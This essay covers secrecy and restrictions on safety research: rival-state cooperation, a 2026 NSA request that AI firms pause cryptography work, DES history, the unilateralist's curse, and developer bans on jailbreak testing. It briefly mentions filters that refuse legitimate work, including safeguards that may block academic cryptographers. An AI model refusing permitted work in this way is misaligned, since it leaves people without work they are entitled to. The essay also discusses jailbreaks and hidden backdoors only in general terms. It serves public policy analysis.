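The safety of Chinese models also affects people outside China. Hugging Face used one to investigate a break-in, and anyone can download several others. American developers therefore have a reason to want Chinese safeguards to work, even if they would prefer that fewer people used the models.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, considered four ways in which such cooperation could go wrong. It could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, reveal other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They then applied these risks to four areas of work:

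| Area | What countries might work on together | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to check a claim, such as how much computing power went into a model | Inspectors learn about secret hardware, or a rival builds in a way to cheat |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident, or standards for safety plans | A country steers the standards to suit its own companies |
| Infrastructure | Testing software or a shared computing centre | The rival uses it to build more powerful models |
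| Evaluations | Tests for dangerous abilities | The tests reveal how to get the most out of a model, or give the rival a target |

"In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?" identifies verification and protocols as the easier areas for cooperation. Protocols mostly consist of what everyone already knows. Verification can be limited to confirming particular claims, and developing the tools in the open would make a hidden backdoor easier to find. Evaluations are harder because some techniques for testing a model also improve it. For instance, asking a model to think step by step made it much better at many tasks.

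The analysis compares risks but leaves measuring the benefits to later work. It also barely covers the filters and training methods that developers keep private. A shared definition of an incident would help two governments understand each other, but it wouldn't prevent a chatbot from explaining how to make poison.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more cautious, and suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical cooperation altogether and discuss matters such as risk management and incident reporting. The United States could also learn from China about incident reporting, which all three of China's regulations on AI systems at the time required in some form.

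### The nuclear locks

Both papers refer to permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. President Kennedy ordered them in June 1962 for all American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them (White House, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, 1962). In the same period the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design. Bucknall and colleagues rely on a 2024 study by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding for their account of this transfer.

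The United States gained from locks on Soviet nuclear weapons because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans. The early locks were also simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Some AI safeguards can be explained in a similar way. For example, a developer could describe a filter that runs alongside a model and reveal almost nothing about how it trained the model. Describing a safety training method that changes the model itself would reveal more.

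The United States did not share its nuclear weapon locks with everyone. According to RAND, American officials feared that better control over its weapons would lead Pakistan to keep them closer to readiness, raising the overall danger. RAND also blames the failure to cooperate with Pakistan and China on a lack of earlier contact between experts, since other conditions tended to favour sharing. The Pakistani case is often the more useful comparison for AI, but the officials' fear was never tested because the United States did not share the locks with Pakistan.

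### Does a safer rival move faster?

RAND similarly argues that a country with better AI safety measures may develop AI faster, just as a driver with better seatbelts and brakes may drive faster. This could happen in two ways, and the evidence for each is different.

A safety method may directly improve a rival's models. The clearest example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Researchers intended it to make models behave, but it also made chatbots useful enough to sell. RAND adds that research into how models work internally has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. Other methods make a model less useful. A rival that copied Fable 5's new filter, for example, would also get its mistaken refusals. Developers can test for this by running a model with and without a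 method and comparing its abilities and running costs. A method that improves neither is unlikely to help a rival in this way.

A rival may also respond to having a safer model by using AI in more dangerous places. Fable 5 gives some support to this, because the new filter helped Anthropic put a suspended model back on sale. Whether the total danger rises depends on how much safer the method makes each use. If it prevents half of all accidents, the rival would have to double its use of AI to have as many as before. If it prevents a tenth, an increase of about 11% is enough. RAND's worry about "marginally safer but still unreliable" systems is therefore reasonable, but it is a much weaker objection to sharing a method that works very well. The calculation treats all accidents as equal, though a rival that moved AI from customer service into missile defence could do far more harm with fewer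 accidents. It also leaves out any military advantage the rival might gain.

Researchers could look for this behaviour by checking whether companies that adopted published safety methods then released models sooner or allowed riskier uses. The comparison would be imperfect, since a company may adopt a safeguard because it has already decided to expand.

Secrecy can't prevent any of this if the rival soon discovers the method independently. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers will probably discover most of what American researchers do, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter if progress speeds up. Developers could estimate their lead by comparing when they first used each safety method with when someone else published it. If the gap is usually three months, keeping a filter secret for a year protects very little, and users of other companies' models go without the filter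 until someone else develops it.

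## What happens when a government asks researchers to stop looking for weaknesses?

Companies usually decide for themselves whether to share their safety research. In 2026, however, the US National Security Agency (NSA) asked some of them to pause a line of research altogether. The research was in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret and proves who sent it. The NSA both breaks other countries' codes and protects America's.

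Almost every secure connection on the internet begins with public-key cryptography, which lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret. The two older kinds are RSA, which relies on the difficulty of splitting a huge number into its prime factors, and elliptic-curve cryptography, which relies on a hard problem about points on a curve. A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems, so the US standards body NIST has approved "post-quantum" replacements, and organisations are slowly moving to them. The main ones, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

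Nobody has proved that any of these problems is hard. Cryptographers trust a scheme because skilled people have spent years trying and failing to break it. If researchers stop looking for weaknesses, failed attacks stop accumulating, and people have less reason to trust the schemes they use.

### HAWK

HAWK, a digital signature scheme, was one of nine candidates for a further NIST standard when Anthropic's Mythos Preview found a better way to attack it. For the smallest version, the attack cut the expected work to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million, according to The Hacker News (2026). The two larger versions were still far too hard to break. But Anthropic estimated that HAWK's keys would have to double in size to restore its original security, which would remove much of the reason to choose it.

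Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*. Their speed is less surprising because they had already had about a month to consider the attack.

Publishing the attack put nobody in danger, because no product depended on HAWK, and it let other cryptographers check the work. If Anthropic had kept quiet, NIST might have made HAWK a standard, and engineers would then have built it into devices that are hard to update. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at breaking codes, because the world is now choosing new ones.

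### The lattice papers

On 16 November Anthropic sent several outside cryptographers drafts of new papers on lattices, according to Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It*. It also gave drafts to the US government. The main paper described a way for a quantum computer to solve some lattice problems faster than known methods, but only for keys far larger than anyone uses.

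Vadim Lyubashevsky, an IBM cryptographer who reviewed the work, said that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the weakest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, according to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*. The result still lowered Anthropic's long-term confidence in structured lattices. Both standards rely on these lattices, whose regular patterns keep keys small. Three other papers raised Anthropic's confidence in unstructured lattices.

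The drafts stayed private for two weeks, and rumours spread during the second. A timeline on thezvi, the blog of the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, begins on 25 November, when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI companies were almost certainly holding back cryptographic "bombshells". The next day *Nature* asked whether AI had cracked internet encryption. According to Freedom Bunker's *Cryptography’s Biggest Names Assemble Code-Break Response Team* (2026), Aaronson then wrote that the result he knew about would not put working systems in imminent danger, but that he had heard rumours of worse.

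On 29 November Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he had received a briefing, posted the main paper's title as a hash, a string of characters computed from the text. Anyone can test guesses against a hash, and by the next morning somebody had worked out the title. Anthropic published the papers that evening.

Elliot Glazer, a mathematician, called the secrecy "shameful" because a harmless result had caused a panic. For this particular paper, the secrecy did more harm than good, at least in hindsight. But two weeks is a short time to check four papers of new mathematics, and the reviewers had an assessment ready the same evening. Publishing immediately also would not have addressed Aaronson's other rumours, which turned out to have some basis.

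### The undisclosed weaknesses

On 2 December the NSA told the operators of US national-security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some systems now in use. In a second statement, the NSA and two other agencies said the advances did not present an immediate and widespread threat. *Latest Quantum Security, PQC, Post-Quantum, Crypto-Agility News* (2026), a specialist site, reports that the NSA did not name an algorithm or change any deadlines.

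Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) backed the warning the next day. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told reporters that the discovery was new, "valid" and related to algorithms in current use, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had reported these to the government and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

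The joint statement also said that the weaknesses were unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers. Much of the commentary had conflated the two.

| | Lattice papers | Undisclosed findings |
|---|---|---|
| Found by | Anthropic | OpenAI and Anthropic, separately |
| What they affect | The mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards | Some cryptography in use, but not those standards |
| Danger now | None at the key sizes people use | No immediate threat, according to the companies and both governments |
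| Who can check this | Anyone | The companies, and the officials and firms they have briefed |

In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) concluded on 3 December that "we are largely fine". This relied mostly on evidence from the lattice papers, which couldn't show whether the other findings were dangerous. It was also a mistake to treat the NSA's warning as proof of the earlier rumours that someone had broken RSA.

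### The request to pause

The public first heard of the NSA's request on 3 December, when the New York Times reported that the agency wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their cryptography research, according to Freedom Bunker's *It's About Keeping It From You* (2026). The NSA reportedly wanted any work that still needed doing to be left to a few people who would consult closely with the agency.

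VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that in the summer OpenAI, Anthropic and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked for a pause.

Accounts conflict on what the companies did next. Reuters reported pauses at three companies, while VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them had complied. The joint statement doesn't mention a request or a pause. It defends testing models for cryptographic skill before release, and cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. A report by the news agency AFP in Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography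 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), took this as apparent confirmation that the tests were continuing.

The accounts may be consistent, since a company could stop developing new attacks and still test each model before releasing it. The request may also have been narrower than "pause" implies, because HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes it as confining the research to tightly defined teams.

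According to VandeHei, intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. A pause limits how much there is to steal, but it does much less to stop others from finding the same weaknesses. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months, although they did not say in their statement that these were the same ones. Other people are also working on these problems. In November, researchers in Singapore and Beijing used AI models to reduce the quantum computation needed to break a common form of RSA. A pause at American companies would not have stopped them, though nobody has a quantum computer that could use their result yet.

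A pause can also leave everyone ignorant of how bad the problem is. If a company stops after developing half an attack, it can't tell whether the other half is a month away or impossible, and how quickly people should replace the affected systems depends on which is true. Small closed teams may also be slow to catch their own mistakes. In July, Claude took about a week to develop an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, and two Anthropic researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident that it was correct.

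Stopping the tests would be worse than stopping work on attacks, because a company might then release a model without knowing it could break codes. OpenAI and Anthropic say they are adding safeguards to keep their models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography. Those safeguards may also block academic cryptographers, much as other filters blocked Hugging Face's security team.

### A warning without details

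The warning did make some organisations move faster. OpenAI and Anthropic brought their migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027, according to WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*. Google and Mozilla announced they would move away from P-256, a common elliptic curve.

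Upgrading encryption quickly matters most for information that has to stay secret for years. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they can decrypt it. No upgrade can protect what they have already recorded, so every month of delay adds to what a future attack would reveal. This is also a good reason to keep the attack method secret, because publishing it could expose the messages already recorded.

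Most organisations had to guess how urgent the problem was from the behaviour of those who knew more. LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists* reports that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that the company had received a briefing and that it was "a big deal", but that he could not give all the details. Prince had said that Cloudflare's timetable would show how much time the company thought it had. Yet the NCSC kept its target of January 2031 for the highest-priority work, four years later than Cloudflare's deadline. Part of the gap makes sense, since Cloudflare can upgrade its own network more easily than a government can replace its old computers, but a hospital still had to decide which of the two informed organisations to follow.

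It also had no way to decide what to replace first. A hospital may use elliptic curves for its website, RSA in its staff cards and either one in medical devices that it can't easily update. The research organisation MITRE found in July that post-quantum key exchange was generally available in five of eight types of business technology, and post-quantum signatures in only two. Windows 11 includes post-quantum options, but Microsoft leaves them off by default.

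Naming the weak algorithm would help these defenders but also show attackers where to look. It might let people replace the algorithm in one year instead of two. In that case, under the exposure model's rule for slow rediscovery, naming it would do more good than harm unless it made attackers at least four times as fast. Naming a particular curve might speed them up that much. Advice to replace one broad family of algorithms before another would reveal much less.

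Specialists were already speculating about P-256. If they are right, a capable attacker has probably made the same guess, and by staying silent the NSA mainly keeps the answer from people who don't follow such arguments. If they are wrong, some defenders have worked on the wrong thing because the NSA stayed silent.

Investors reacted too. Bitcoin relies on elliptic-curve cryptography, although the NSA never identified Bitcoin's version as weak. The price fell from above $59,000 on the afternoon of 2 December to $48,260 two days later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why a cybersecurity scare sent bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies down sharply* (2026). Early on 5 December it dropped below $41,000, about half its level on 4 November, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026). This implies a price of around $82,000 on 4 November,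 so more than half of the month's decline came before the warning.

The investors may have been acting reasonably, because Bitcoin has no chief executive who can order an upgrade and its developers' proposals have no activation date. A more precise warning could have reassured them or made the fall worse, depending on its contents.

The lack of details also made false claims harder to dismiss. On 4 December the investor Martin Shkreli jokingly announced a proof that ordinary computers could match quantum ones, and OpenAI's Mark Chen had to deny it.

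People also had to take the word of an agency with a poor record on this subject. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA had pushed a flawed random-number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, into a NIST standard. NIST dropped it in 2014. Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman who once tried to bar NIST from letting the NSA alter its standards, predicts that AI will expose other secret backdoors. He gives no evidence that the current findings are backdoors, and the companies say the weaknesses are in the mathematics and have always existed. But outsiders can't check that claim while the findings are secret.

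### The Cryptography Incident Review Group

One answer to this problem is to let independent experts examine a finding before the public sees it. In late November, 21 cryptographers from universities and industry launched the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) to advise on how to prepare for a cryptographic break, how to disclose it and whom to tell. The members, who include Dan Boneh of Stanford and Matthew Green, all serve in a personal capacity, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026).

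The launch made the rumours worse. Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to the group's website on 29 November, and the post had more than 1.9 million views by midday. Weis had to explain that CIRG was not an Anthropic group and that he was not announcing anything. Knodel said it was ironic that people took a group set up to give calm advice as evidence of a catastrophe.

CIRG's first statement was more useful than its launch. It was published alongside the lattice papers, so readers did not have to rely on Anthropic's opinion of its own work. The group advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards and to choose the highest security level they could support. It also encouraged them to combine schemes based on different mathematics and to build systems that let them replace a scheme quickly.

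CIRG also asked AI companies to reveal which attacks they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had put in. One of its members, Chris Peikert, had made a similar request on 20 November and asked that academics get access to the strongest models. He argued that uncertainty about AI's results "muddies decisions about which schemes to trust" and could lead to needless changes. A list of failed attacks would help defenders rank their systems. It would also save attackers some wasted effort, but it would help them less than a working method would.

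Free Press Journal's *'Not An Anthropic Group'* reported that the group's website did not explain how it would choose incidents, how it would publish its findings or whether it had any formal authority. Some members also have an interest in the outcome. Lyubashevsky works for IBM, which developed the algorithms behind both standards he helped assess, and Peikert is chief scientific officer at Algorand, a cryptocurrency business. The field is so specialised that there may be no reviewers without a stake. More seriously, CIRG's November statement covers only the lattice papers, so the public has no independent assessment of the undisclosed weaknesses.

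### Differential cryptanalysis

The NSA had helped keep a code-breaking method secret half a century earlier. In the early 1970s IBM designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. By 1974 the designers knew of an attack now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and looks at how the encrypted versions differ. Some differences turn up more often than they would by chance, and these gradually reveal the key.

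IBM built DES to resist the attack but did not explain how. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, gave the reason in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). After discussions with the NSA, IBM had decided that explaining the design would reveal a technique that worked against many other ciphers, and would weaken America's advantage over other countries. The technique stayed secret until Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, two cryptographers in Israel, discovered it independently and published it in 1990.

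The secrecy did little harm to people who used DES, because they already had the defence. It protected the NSA's ability to read messages in weaker ciphers, though how much the agency used the method is not public. The people harmed were those who designed or used the weaker ciphers. The Japanese telephone company NTT introduced one called FEAL in 1987, and differential cryptanalysis worked very well against it. Anyone who relied on FEAL had been exposed to whoever already knew the method.

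The silence also damaged trust in DES. IBM had chosen parts of the design to make the cipher stronger but wouldn't explain them, so critics suspected for years that the NSA had hidden a backdoor in them. DES did have a real weakness, its short key, but the dispute over that was separate and public.

This precedent gives limited support to the 2026 request. IBM put the defence into DES before anyone relied on it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in cryptography that people still use. The secret lasted about 16 years, but few people outside governments studied the subject then. Nobody should count on a secret lasting that long now that several companies have models that can do the research.

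### The Public Cryptography Study Group

The NSA also tried to influence what academics published. In 1977 one of its employees, Joseph Meyer, sent a letter warning a professional society for engineers that publishing research on cryptography might break export laws. He wrote as a private citizen, but MIT held up copies of the paper describing RSA for several months while its lawyers considered the risk. In 1978 the government put secrecy orders on two inventions, including an encryption device by the computer scientist George Davida, then lifted them after protests.

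The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then looked for a formal arrangement. The American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, which in 1981 recommended a voluntary trial in which researchers would send papers to the NSA before publication and the agency could ask for changes. A committee would advise on disagreements, but authors would remain free to publish. Davida, a member of the group, dissented, arguing that restraints would harm research and the private organisations that needed good encryption.

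The review protected the NSA's intelligence work but might have harmed future users of encryption. The early pressure led MIT to delay the RSA paper for months. The voluntary review probably did much less harm, because authors could ignore it and public research kept growing. It also gave the NSA little control. In 1989 the agency asked Xerox not to publish a paper on fast encryption by its researcher Ralph Merkle, but someone with a copy passed it to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online.

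A government request is harder for an AI company to refuse in 2026 than it was for a professor in 1981, who needed nobody's permission to publish. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. A company that offends the NSA may therefore worry about its next product. An informal request can then work much like an order, but without the published reasons or right of appeal that an order might include.

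Reuters has also reported possible rules on clearance and on giving the government a first look at new findings. A first look would help the NSA protect American systems and warn others. It would also give the agency time to use a weakness itself, as it did for more than five years with EternalBlue. If clearance means an American security clearance, the rules could exclude many of the people best able to check the work. CIRG's members in Europe and Asia, for example, might not have been allowed to see a result like Anthropic's lattice papers before publication.

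## Is it ever right to stop others from researching countermeasures?

Stopping other people's research needs more justification than keeping one's own secret. If a company keeps quiet about the poison flaw in its chatbot, other people can still find the flaw and warn users. If it also threatens to sue anyone who looks, many careful researchers will leave the chatbot alone, and users will lose their best protection against the company's silence. The NSA's request to AI companies in 2026 had the same drawback.

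Stopping a line of research is also harder to judge than withholding a finding, because whoever stops it has to guess what it would have found and may never learn whether the guess was right. Someone who withholds a finding can examine it and consider who would use it. Stopping research is also harder to undo, since a research group that has broken up may take years to rebuild, while a withheld finding can be published the next day.

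Restricting research sometimes does less harm than keeping secrets. The NSA's silence about EternalBlue probably did more damage than most research bans ever will, and hardly anyone would object if a university stopped a student from growing anthrax in a kitchen. But anyone who wants to stop research should have to make the case, and if the evidence is evenly balanced, the research should go ahead.

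A restriction on research improves the odds that well-meaning researchers find a flaw before attackers do only if it slows attackers by a larger proportion than it slows researchers. Suppose we add rates of discovery to the exposure model, with attackers finding the poison flaw at a rate of 0.1 a month and researchers finding it at 0.3 a month. The chance that attackers find it first is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3), or 25%. A ban that drives away two-thirds of the researchers and none of the attackers raises that chance to 50%. A ban that halves both rates leaves it at 25% and only delays discovery.

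### Findings that nobody can take back

Some discoveries could help someone kill a very large number of people. Researchers who wait can still go ahead later, but nobody can make the world forget a discovery. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits in 1859. He reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm, but rabbits became the country's most hated pest.

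But waiting also has permanent effects if the research would have led to a vaccine, because people will die without it. And the argument seems to support limiting the release of findings rather than the search for them. A supporter of restriction can answer that it is hard to do the research without releasing the findings, because researchers talk. Bostrom and colleagues imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publication is too risky, but one mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

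That answer is convincing when the discovery is unlikely to lead to a fix. It is much weaker for the poison flaw, which the company can at least partly repair within months of hearing about it.

Findings can also be stolen, as EternalBlue was. The risk of theft is a reason for researchers to guard their results, keep few copies and delete what they don't need. It is a weaker reason not to do the research, and it applies most strongly to whoever holds the most findings. A spy agency that stopped outsiders from finding flaws while it stored its own findings would make its collection more valuable to a thief.

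But security can fail even at the institutions that should be best at it. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes three lapses that leading American government laboratories reported in 2014. They had shipped live anthrax in place of inactivated samples, found smallpox vials that should have been removed or destroyed 35 years earlier, and contaminated a mild flu virus with a deadly one. Although these were accidents rather than thefts, they are a good reason to doubt any plan that depends on nothing ever escaping.

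### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose five researchers independently discover the same dangerous method, and each will publish it if they think publication would do more good than harm. All five are honest and mean well, but their estimates differ. It takes only one of them to publish, so the most optimistic researcher decides the outcome. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

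In their model, publication has a true value V, and each person's estimate is V plus a random error. When V is negative, the chance p that one person wrongly thinks it positive is 1 − F(−V), where F gives the probability that the error falls below a given size. With N people making independent errors, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, p is about 16%. The chance of publication then rises quickly with the size of the group:

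| People able to publish | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 20 | 97% |

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The researchers could share their evidence, though this is awkward when the dispute is about whether to share it. Each could assume that everyone else has decided against acting, and so require a higher estimate of the action's value before going ahead. If true values vary around zero as widely as the errors in estimating them, two people should act only on estimates above 0.54, and four people only on estimates above 1. Or the researchers could "comply in action, defy in thought," as the paper puts it, by keeping their own opinions but letting the group decide.

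In the model, if the five researchers follow a majority vote, the chance of a harmful publication falls from 58% to about 3%. This depends on their errors being independent. If all five have read the same misleading paper, they will probably make the same mistake, and voting won't correct it.

The case for deferring to the group applies only to people who are acting for the common good and who could each act alone, and they need to hold back only enough to cancel the bias toward acting. If a group already discourages independent action too much, more deference makes things worse. Bostrom and colleagues think the case is decisive only where the unilateralist's curse is stronger than any existing pressure against acting alone.

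Critics say this pressure is usually the stronger of the two. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* lists people who did great good by defying those around them, including Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler, and argues that loyalty, punishment and conformity already hold most people back. Bostrom and colleagues partly concede this. They accept that officials with access to the Pentagon Papers would probably have voted against Daniel Ellsberg's decision to leak those documents about the Vietnam War. But they reply that history may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the vote should perhaps include outsiders.

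The second part of that reply matters a lot for research on flaws, because a vote among the people able to publish a jailbreak leaves out the chatbot's users, who bear the risk whether or not it is published. The vote may also leave out people who thought the work was a bad idea and so never learned to do it, which would bias the result towards publishing.

The unilateralist's curse also affects people who can block research. Bostrom and colleagues point out that when any member of a group can veto a project, the most pessimistic member decides, and the mathematics is the same with the signs reversed. Suppose a piece of defensive research has a value of +1, and five agencies each veto it if they estimate its value to be negative. If their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the chance that at least one blocks it is 58%. The curse is therefore a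 good argument against letting one person decide, whether that person is a researcher with a dangerous paper or an official with a veto, but it doesn't show that research should stop.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks society often copes with the problem already. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials are designed to catch the dangers. The curse matters most where no later step would catch a mistake, as with new technologies, poorly regulated fields and small chances of enormous harm. Armstrong put future AI, but not the AI of 2016, in all three categories. By this test, a jailbreak that a company can repair within days needs much less group approval than a method for making a pandemic virus.

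### Defences that frighten a rival

Critics of missile defence argued that a purely defensive invention could be dangerous even if it worked. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each relied on being able to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A shield might not stop a full attack, but it might stop the few missiles a country had left after being hit first. The country without a shield would then have reason to build more missiles, or to fire early in a crisis before its missiles were destroyed. The two governments accepted enough of this reasoning to limit missile defences in a 1972 treaty, from which the United States withdrew in 2002.

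Under this argument, a government should leave its own citizens exposed so that a rival can feel safe, and those citizens may reasonably object that they never agreed to this. Supporters of deterrence reply that an imperfect shield would still let through enough warheads to destroy cities, so people are safer if the war never starts. Sharing the shield could in theory satisfy everyone. Ronald Reagan offered to share American missile defences with the Soviet Union, but Mikhail Gorbachev didn't believe him.

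This is mainly an argument against building and deploying a shield, because a rival fears one that works. It is weaker against early research, which may show that the shield would never work. It also applies only to defences that threaten a rival's ability to retaliate. A filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make poison does not threaten that ability. Stronger encryption could unsettle a government that relies on intercepted messages for warning of an attack, but that government can use the same encryption to protect itself. The case for restraint is much stronger for a system that could locate every missile submarine.

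### What people at risk can claim

If I know that you are in serious danger, and you could do something about it, I should warn you as long as I can do so without much sacrifice. The law sometimes recognises this duty to warn even where confidentiality is normally protected. In the Tarasoff case, California's Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that a therapist who concludes that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person, which may include a warning.

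A warning may also reach attackers, or frighten people who can't do anything about the danger. But being owed a warning doesn't entitle someone to the method. A therapist, for example, can tell someone to stay away from home without sharing the patient's file.

A ban on research interferes with people's ability to protect themselves, though it doesn't directly break the duty to warn, because nobody yet knows what to warn them about. The developer of a homework app, for example, has good reason to test the model its pupils use. If the model's maker forbids such tests, it should at least run them itself and report the results, since nobody else can.

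Self-defence doesn't entitle people to endanger their neighbours. A laboratory that creates a dangerous virus to prepare for it puts the public at risk, whereas testing a chatbot for harmful answers endangers almost nobody until those answers spread.

Consent is harder to use as an argument because it counts against both sides. The chatbot's users never agreed to live with an undiscovered flaw, and the people living near a virus laboratory never agreed to its experiments. Nobody can ask everyone, so representation for the people who bear the larger risk matters more in practice. The company's lawyers don't represent its users, and a panel of virologists doesn't represent the laboratory's neighbours.

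### Attackers who ignore the rules

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) distinguishes caution in disclosing a discovery from slowing discovery itself. Goldwasser supports caution, particularly when people need time to assess a threat and repair their systems. But she doesn't think anyone can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within national borders or a handful of AI laboratories. If hostile researchers keep working while honest ones stop, the honest ones lose the chance to find a weakness first. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in people's trust in cryptography, but that doesn't weaken her reasoning.

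A restriction can still be useful even if attackers ignore it, just as laws against burglary are. If the best laboratories are two years ahead of everyone else, stopping their research might delay an attack by up to two years. That delay helps if defenders use it to replace weak systems, but they will use it badly if they don't know which systems are weak or how urgent the problem is. The size of the lead is also a guess, since even the best studies of software disagree widely about how quickly others rediscover a flaw.

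The effect of a ban depends heavily on the resources the research requires. Anyone with an internet connection can try to jailbreak a chatbot, so a ban mainly stops people who obey rules. Work on dangerous viruses needs samples, trained staff and a secure laboratory, so a government can stop a larger share of the people able to do it by withholding money or permits. The argument that adversaries will ignore a ban is therefore strong for jailbreaks and mathematics and weaker for virology.

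### Restrictors with something to gain

A government may restrict defensive research because it wants to keep using a weakness that researchers would expose, and a company may do so to avoid embarrassment. A selfish motive doesn't make a restriction wrong, since there may also be good reasons for it. But when those reasons are secret, outsiders can judge them only by the record and interests of whoever imposed the restriction.

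The NSA finds it particularly hard to reassure people about encryption because it weakened an earlier standard. In 2022 its director of cybersecurity, Rob Joyce, said the new post-quantum standards had no backdoors. Techdirt's *NSA Swears On The Body Of Ed Snowden It Will Not Backdoor* (2022) replied that someone planning a backdoor would say exactly that. An honest official would say it too, so the denial isn't evidence of a backdoor, but the reply shows how little reassurance the agency can now give, even when it is telling the truth. Replacing the officials wouldn't solve this, but letting someone who doesn't share the agency's interests examine the evidence might.

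### Companies and states as restrictors

These arguments lead to different conclusions depending on who is doing the restricting:

| | Developer that bars probing of its model | Company that blocks a competitor's safety work | State that limits private or foreign research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the findings cause lasting, widespread harm? | Sometimes, but the company can often repair the flaw | Rarely | In a few fields |
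| Does the restriction stop attackers? | Hardly at all | No | Partly, if the work needs rare equipment |
| What might the restrictor gain? | A better reputation | Customers | Intelligence, or an advantage over rivals |
| Who can hold it to account? | Customers, if they find out | Courts, slowly | Its own citizens, but not foreigners |

Developers have good reasons to restrict some testing. Testers can overload servers or expose other customers' data, and a criminal can claim to be doing research. But a broad ban on probing mostly deters people who were never going to misuse what they found. The unilateralist's curse applies to a public chatbot because thousands of people can test it and any of them might publish a dangerous prompt. That risk is a reason to delay publishing the prompt rather than to forbid the test.

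The safe harbor that Longpre and Appel propose would keep the useful rules. A developer could take legal action only if it had evidence that a researcher had broken them, so the burden of proof would rightly fall on the developer. Longpre and Appel also want testers to be able to report anonymously, which would help those who don't trust developers to honor the safe harbor.

The question is harder when a developer controls the tool that researchers need. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, are adding safeguards to keep their models from helping with new attacks on encryption. For now, refusing access is different from stopping the research, because cryptographers can still work by hand or use another model. But as AI models get further ahead of unaided mathematicians, refusal will come closer to stopping the research, and the companies will owe outsiders a better way to apply for access.

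Companies have the weakest case when they block a competitor's safety work. Suppose a competitor wants to study why the poison flaw affects both chatbots, and the first company closes the competitor's account or threatens to sue. The competitor's users bear the risk, while the first company gains if the competing chatbot looks dangerous. Declining to share a filter is quite different, because the competitor can still build its own. The best defence for blocking the work is that "safety research" could be a cover for copying the model. But the company can forbid copying and still allow the tests, perhaps with limits on how many answers the competitor collects. I can think of hardly any case that would justify further restrictions.

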